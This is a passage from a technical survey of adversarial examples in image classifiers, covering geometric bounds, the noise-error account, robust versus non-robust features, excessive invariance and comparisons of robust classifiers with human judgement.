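Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested this on an artificial task in *Adversarial Spheres*, later retitled *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. One class is a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, and the other is a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones.

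They then attacked it with projected gradient descent, rescaling the point after each step so it stayed on its own sphere and kept its true class. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

For a classifier with accuracy p on the inner sphere, the largest possible average distance is approximately

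Φ⁻¹(p)/√n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function from the section on smoothing. Doubling the distance from 0.10 to 0.21 means reducing the error rate from one in 100 to about one in 600,000. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million weights, and all of them came close to this limit whenever their error rate was high enough to measure. On this task, the only way to move the errors much farther away is to have fewer of them.

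A simpler network shows how such rare errors arise. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 coefficients, and it classifies every point correctly only if every coefficient lies between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million test points, although most of its coefficients were wrong (325 in the text, 394 in a figure caption). For a random point, coefficients that are too high and too low cancel out, but an attacker moves the point towards the axes where the coefficients are too high. With unlimited training data, the same network got every coefficient right and had no adversarial examples.

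The limit therefore doesn't make errors inevitable. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another nearly perfect classifier for the spheres, based on distances between points. Two random points are almost always about 1.41 apart on the inner sphere and 1.84 apart on the outer one, so a new point with many close neighbours belongs to the inner sphere.

The distance of 0.18 is also more than half the gap between the two spheres, which is 0.3. If the attacker could move points off the spheres, a perfect classifier with its boundary halfway between them would have that boundary 0.15 from every point. Image classifiers fail at a much smaller fraction of the distance between classes.

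Gilmer and colleagues tested whether a similar limit could explain errors on MNIST. They defined a hypothetical set of errors made up of all images beyond a certain point along the direction in which digits vary most. This set contained 1% of the test digits, and the average distance from a digit to the set was 6.59. A real convolutional network had a lower error rate, 0.7%, but the average distance from a digit to an error was only 1.3. The error rate alone therefore cannot explain why MNIST networks are so easy to fool.

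Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, locate the errors off the data surface. If natural images occupy a low-dimensional surface, many directions lead off it, and a boundary that separates the classes well on the surface can still be wrong just beside it. The attack on the spheres shows that errors can also be found without leaving the surface, but attacks on photographs are not restricted to staying on it.

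### Bounds for any classifier

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the argument to images with pixel values between 0 and 1, which fill a cube. Suppose a classifier gives some class at most half of the cube. A random image from that class is then either misclassified or within an L2 distance ε of a wrong label, with probability at least

1 − U exp(−2πε²)/(2πε).

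Here U is the greatest density of the class, relative to images spread evenly over the whole cube. If U = 1, the class looks like random static, and the probability is at least 93% at ε = 0.5 and more than 99.9% at ε = 1. The formula does not depend on the number of pixels.

The formula's usefulness depends on U, which is enormous for real images. If a class of CIFAR-10 images used only half the brightness range of each colour value and was otherwise random, U would be 2³⁰⁷². The formula would then give no useful bound for budgets below about 18, more than half the length of an average CIFAR-10 image. Photographs are much more concentrated, since neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. If they lie on a surface of lower dimension, U is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues answer that adding a little noise to every image thickens the surface, but the density of the thickened class may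 still be huge.

Shafahi and colleagues also used their theory to separate the effects of image resolution and complexity. Replacing each MNIST pixel with a 2 × 2 block of identical pixels doubles the L2 distance between any two digits, and they proved that it also exactly doubles the fundamental limit. The accuracy curves of adversarially trained networks at 28, 56 and 112 pixels a side stretched as predicted. CIFAR-10 images have almost the same number of values as the 56-pixel digits (3,072 and 3,136), but networks trained on them were far easier to fool. They attribute this partly to the greater variety of photographs, which lowers U.

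They suspect that their robust MNIST networks were near the fundamental limit. This is hard to judge because they tested the networks with projected gradient descent, an attack that has led to large overestimates of L2 robustness on MNIST.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, replaced the density assumption with one about how images arise. They suppose that a generator turns a vector z of d independent normal variables into an image, and that moving z by a distance t moves the image by at most Lt. If no class receives more than half the images, the share of images within a distance η of a different label is at least

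1 − √(π/2) exp(−η²/(2L²)).

For η = 2L, this is 83%. If the generator preserves typical lengths, an average image has length about √d, so 2L is a small fraction of that length when d is large and L is moderate. The same reasoning partly explains why adversarial examples transfer between classifiers, because two classifiers that rarely disagree must share many of them.

The bound covers only perturbed images that the generator could produce, but an unrestricted attacker can do at least as well. Fawzi and colleagues proved that if a classifier first replaces each input with the nearest image the generator can make, as Defense-GAN tries to do, the smallest unrestricted perturbation that changes its prediction is at least half the size of the smallest restricted one.

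They trained generators with d = 100 and compared the bound with measured distances. The table gives the distance within which a quarter of the generated images change label, as a fraction of average image length.

| Dataset and network | Upper limit for any classifier | Measured, generated images only | Measured, any image |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, ResNet-101 | 0.36 | 0.031 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 0.10 | 0.0059 | 0.0002 |
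| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained Wide ResNet | 0.10 | 0.0083 | 0.0020 |

For CIFAR-10, 0.10 is a total length of roughly 2.9, so the bound allows a classifier to keep its label on three-quarters of the images at nearly six times the usual budget of 0.5. This is far above what present networks achieve, so the bound gives no reason to think that they have reached a limit.

The theorem also applies to human vision, since a person who labels images is a classifier. If natural images came from a smooth generator with a very large d, tiny perturbations would fool people. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if people are robust, natural images do not come from such a generator. This is also the best reply to the claim that these theorems prove robust vision is impossible, because the more severe the predicted limit, the more likely it is that real images violate the assumption behind it.

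### Predicting the distance from errors in noise

Without making assumptions about the distribution of images, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, asked whether adversarial examples are closer than a network's error rate on noisy images would suggest. If the decision boundary is flat and the error rate is μ in Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the nearest error is at a distance of −σΦ⁻¹(μ), the same half-space formula that underlies randomized smoothing. For a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, this distance is 0.23, far less than the L2 norm of the noise.

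For each test image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate and used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most distances were close to those predicted for a flat decision boundary, both for ordinary networks and for networks trained with noise, so a flat boundary is a good first approximation. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most, and its errors were farther away than predicted.

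Individual images fit less well. In one ImageNet example, the formula predicted an error of a particular class at 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. An untargeted attack found a different wrong label at only 0.024. In a CIFAR-10 example, Ford and colleagues predicted 0.081 and measured 0.159. (They give an error rate of 0.21% for this image, which would predict 0.115. Their prediction matches a rate of 2.1%, so the decimal point is probably misplaced.)

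For images that already contain noise, an isoperimetric inequality makes the formula a strict upper limit, so the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), whatever the shape of the boundary. At σ = 0.6, keeping that distance above 3.0 would require an error rate below one in three million. An ImageNet network trained on noise of this strength misclassified about 40% of noisy test images.

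The strict limit does not cover clean images, which matters on MNIST. Mądry and colleagues' network compares pixels with thresholds. Adversarial training had made it more robust to small L∞ perturbations, but it classified only 78.2% of digits correctly in noise of σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network.

Ford and colleagues recommend testing new defences in Gaussian noise, a quick check that doesn't require building an attack. The ImageNet defences they tested, including bit-depth reduction, JPEG compression, total variation minimisation and Pixel Deflection, had all failed against adaptive attacks, and none improved accuracy in the noise.

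### Features that people cannot see

The noise results predict how far away the errors are but do not explain why networks react so strongly to faint patterns. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the patterns are real evidence about the class. They defined a feature as any function f of the image x, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if that average stays positive when an attacker perturbs every image within the budget. Ordinary training rewards all useful features, including those an attacker can reverse.

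To test this, they changed the training images but not the training method. They built four datasets from ordinary ones, using L2 budgets of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

They built the "robust" dataset using a network adversarially trained at the L2 budget. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and changed it by gradient descent until it produced the same response in the network's last hidden layer as the original. The new image keeps the original's label and should contain mainly the features that the robust network uses. They made a "non-robust" dataset in the same way from an ordinary network. They then trained new networks on each dataset with standard training and tested them on the unaltered CIFAR-10 test set.

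| Training | No attack | L2 budget 0.25 | L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary images, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| "Non-robust" dataset | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| "Robust" dataset | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| "Robust" dataset, started from noise | 84.1% | 48.3% | 29.4% |

Changing the images alone produced some robustness. Ilyas and colleagues attacked one of these networks with up to 2,500 steps and with Carlini and Wagner's loss, and its accuracy at an L2 bound of 0.25 levelled off at 48.3%. This was still far below what adversarial training achieves.

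To make the other two datasets, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image, within the same budgets, until an ordinary network assigned it to a different class, and then relabelled it as that class. Every new label looks wrong to a person. They drew the new class at random for one dataset, and for the other they always used the next class in the list, so that all the cats might be labelled "dog".

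| Training images | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Nine-class ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random new label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, next class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% accuracy on either test. In the "next class" version, a network that relied on visible shapes would learn to shift every label by one class and would get almost every test image wrong. Yet the trained networks did much better than chance on unaltered photographs, so the perturbations must contain patterns that help identify the real classes. This also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar images learn similar patterns. Of five architectures, those that learned most from the perturbed images were also the ones the original adversarial examples fooled most often.

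The online journal *Distill* published a set of responses to the work of Ilyas and colleagues. According to Ilyas and colleagues, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer, and networks could not learn the real classes from them. At least some adversarial examples are therefore quirks of one network. Gabriel Goh estimated that robust features leaking into the perturbations contributed a small part of the accuracy in the random-label experiment. Goh also pointed out that the formal definition of a useful non-robust feature would include a mixture of a robust feature and useless noise. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition is too broad, but reply that networks could not have learned from such mixtures in their experiments. They do not claim that non-robust features cause every adversarial example.

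Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tried to measure the two causes separately, using L∞ budgets. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights. If a perturbation also changes the copies' predictions, it probably manipulates features of the data. If it changes only the attacked network's prediction, they call it a bug. On CIFAR-10, a sizable share of successful perturbations were bugs at small budgets, but most used features at larger ones. Bugs were also fragile. The random crops, rotations and colour changes used in training removed the effect of about 86% of perturbations designed not to transfer, while 95% of ordinary ones kept their target label. Adversarial training protected against both bugs and perturbations that use features. They also found non-robust features left in the "robust"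 dataset, which helps explain why training on it gives less robustness than adversarial training.

The feature account and the geometric account are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. In a simple example, two classes differ in two measurements. The first averages +1 or −1, depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 or −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The second is more informative, so the most accurate linear classifier weights it 40 times as heavily. This classifier is 98.7% accurate, compared with 84.1% for one that uses only the first measurement, but the distance from each class's centre to the boundary is only 0.125, compared with 1. Noise with σ = 0.1 causes errors 10.6% of the time at the centre, and applying the half-space formula to that rate also gives a distance of 0.125. Ford and colleagues' argument relates the distance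 to the errors under noise, and Ilyas and colleagues' explains why training produces that boundary.

Ilyas and colleagues argue that concentration of measure cannot fully explain adversarial examples, because people have trained reasonably robust classifiers on standard datasets. They propose that classifiers are vulnerable because they rely on features that are predictive but not robust. If so, the conflict between robustness and accuracy that Tsipras and colleagues described may persist even with unlimited data.

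### When the true class changes

All these bounds concern the length of a perturbation, which is a poor guide to what people see. Fawzi and colleagues note that human perception is much harder to quantify. Brightening every value of a CIFAR-10 image by a tenth of the full range is a perturbation of length 5.5, eleven times the standard budget, but people would still name the same object. On MNIST, adding a white bar eight pixels long and two pixels thick is a perturbation of length only 4, and in the right place it turns a 1 into a 7.

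In a more extreme example from ImageNet, Ford and colleagues altered a photograph so that it still looked similar to the original but was farther from it in L2 distance than an unrelated test-set photograph was. Robustness within an L2 ball also does little to predict robustness to other changes that people ignore. Under the strongest loss of contrast in a standard CIFAR-10 test, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network was 55.3% accurate, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary one.

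L2 length works better as a guarantee that a change is small. Ford and colleagues searched for ImageNet perturbations that minimised visual similarity, as measured by a standard index that compares local brightness, contrast and structure. They could see almost no difference when the perturbations had a length below 5. The usual ImageNet budget of 3.0 is therefore well inside the range where the true class stays the same.

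Robustness is more tightly limited on MNIST. If two digits of different classes are 9 apart, the straight line between them must cross a decision boundary. Their distances to the nearest decision boundary therefore add up to at most 9, so they cannot both exceed 4.5. Because the nearest digit of another class is usually closer than 9, high robust accuracy at a budget of 4.5 would suggest a faulty attack or a classifier that ignores real changes to the digit.

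Standard attacks cannot detect the second fault, because they search only for changes in the predicted label. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) returns to the concentric spheres with a classifier that uses only some of the coordinates. One attack changes those coordinates and adjusts the others to keep the point on its sphere. Another changes only the coordinates that the classifier ignores.

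Gilmer and colleagues calculated that in 2,000 dimensions, a classifier could ignore 62% of the coordinates and still have an error rate of about 10⁻¹⁴. For a typical point on the inner sphere, the part this classifier uses has length 0.62 and the ignored part has length 0.79. If the classifier's threshold is halfway between the typical values for the two spheres, a move of about 0.12 along the inner sphere can change the predicted label without changing the true class. Lengthening only the ignored part by 0.36 moves the point to the outer sphere, which changes the true class but not the predicted label. Raising the threshold would make the first attack harder on inner points but would not affect the second.

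### Robust classifiers and human judgement

If robust training removed only the features that people cannot see, robust classifiers should classify images roughly as people do. Earlier experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 gave this some support. When researchers generated images that a robust and an ordinary network classified differently, people tended to agree with the robust one.

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) compared four ImageNet classifiers adversarially trained at an L∞ budget of 4/255, so the results apply only indirectly to L2 training. For each pair of classifiers, they searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures that the two networks confidently placed in different classes, such as lion and race car. Sixty people then chose between the two classes for 1,008 images, with ten judgements per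 image.

Each of the four networks agreed with individual people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the images made with it. These scores had to average about 50%, because the two networks used for each image gave different answers and each human answer agreed with exactly one of them. An average near 50% therefore doesn't indicate poor performance. The scores were similar enough that no network was clearly closer to people than the others. People mostly agreed on what the pictures showed, and the majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

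A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the images. On average, they agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The classifiers had clearly learned some, but not all, of how people categorise images. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs, because these images were chosen for being ones that robust networks classified differently.
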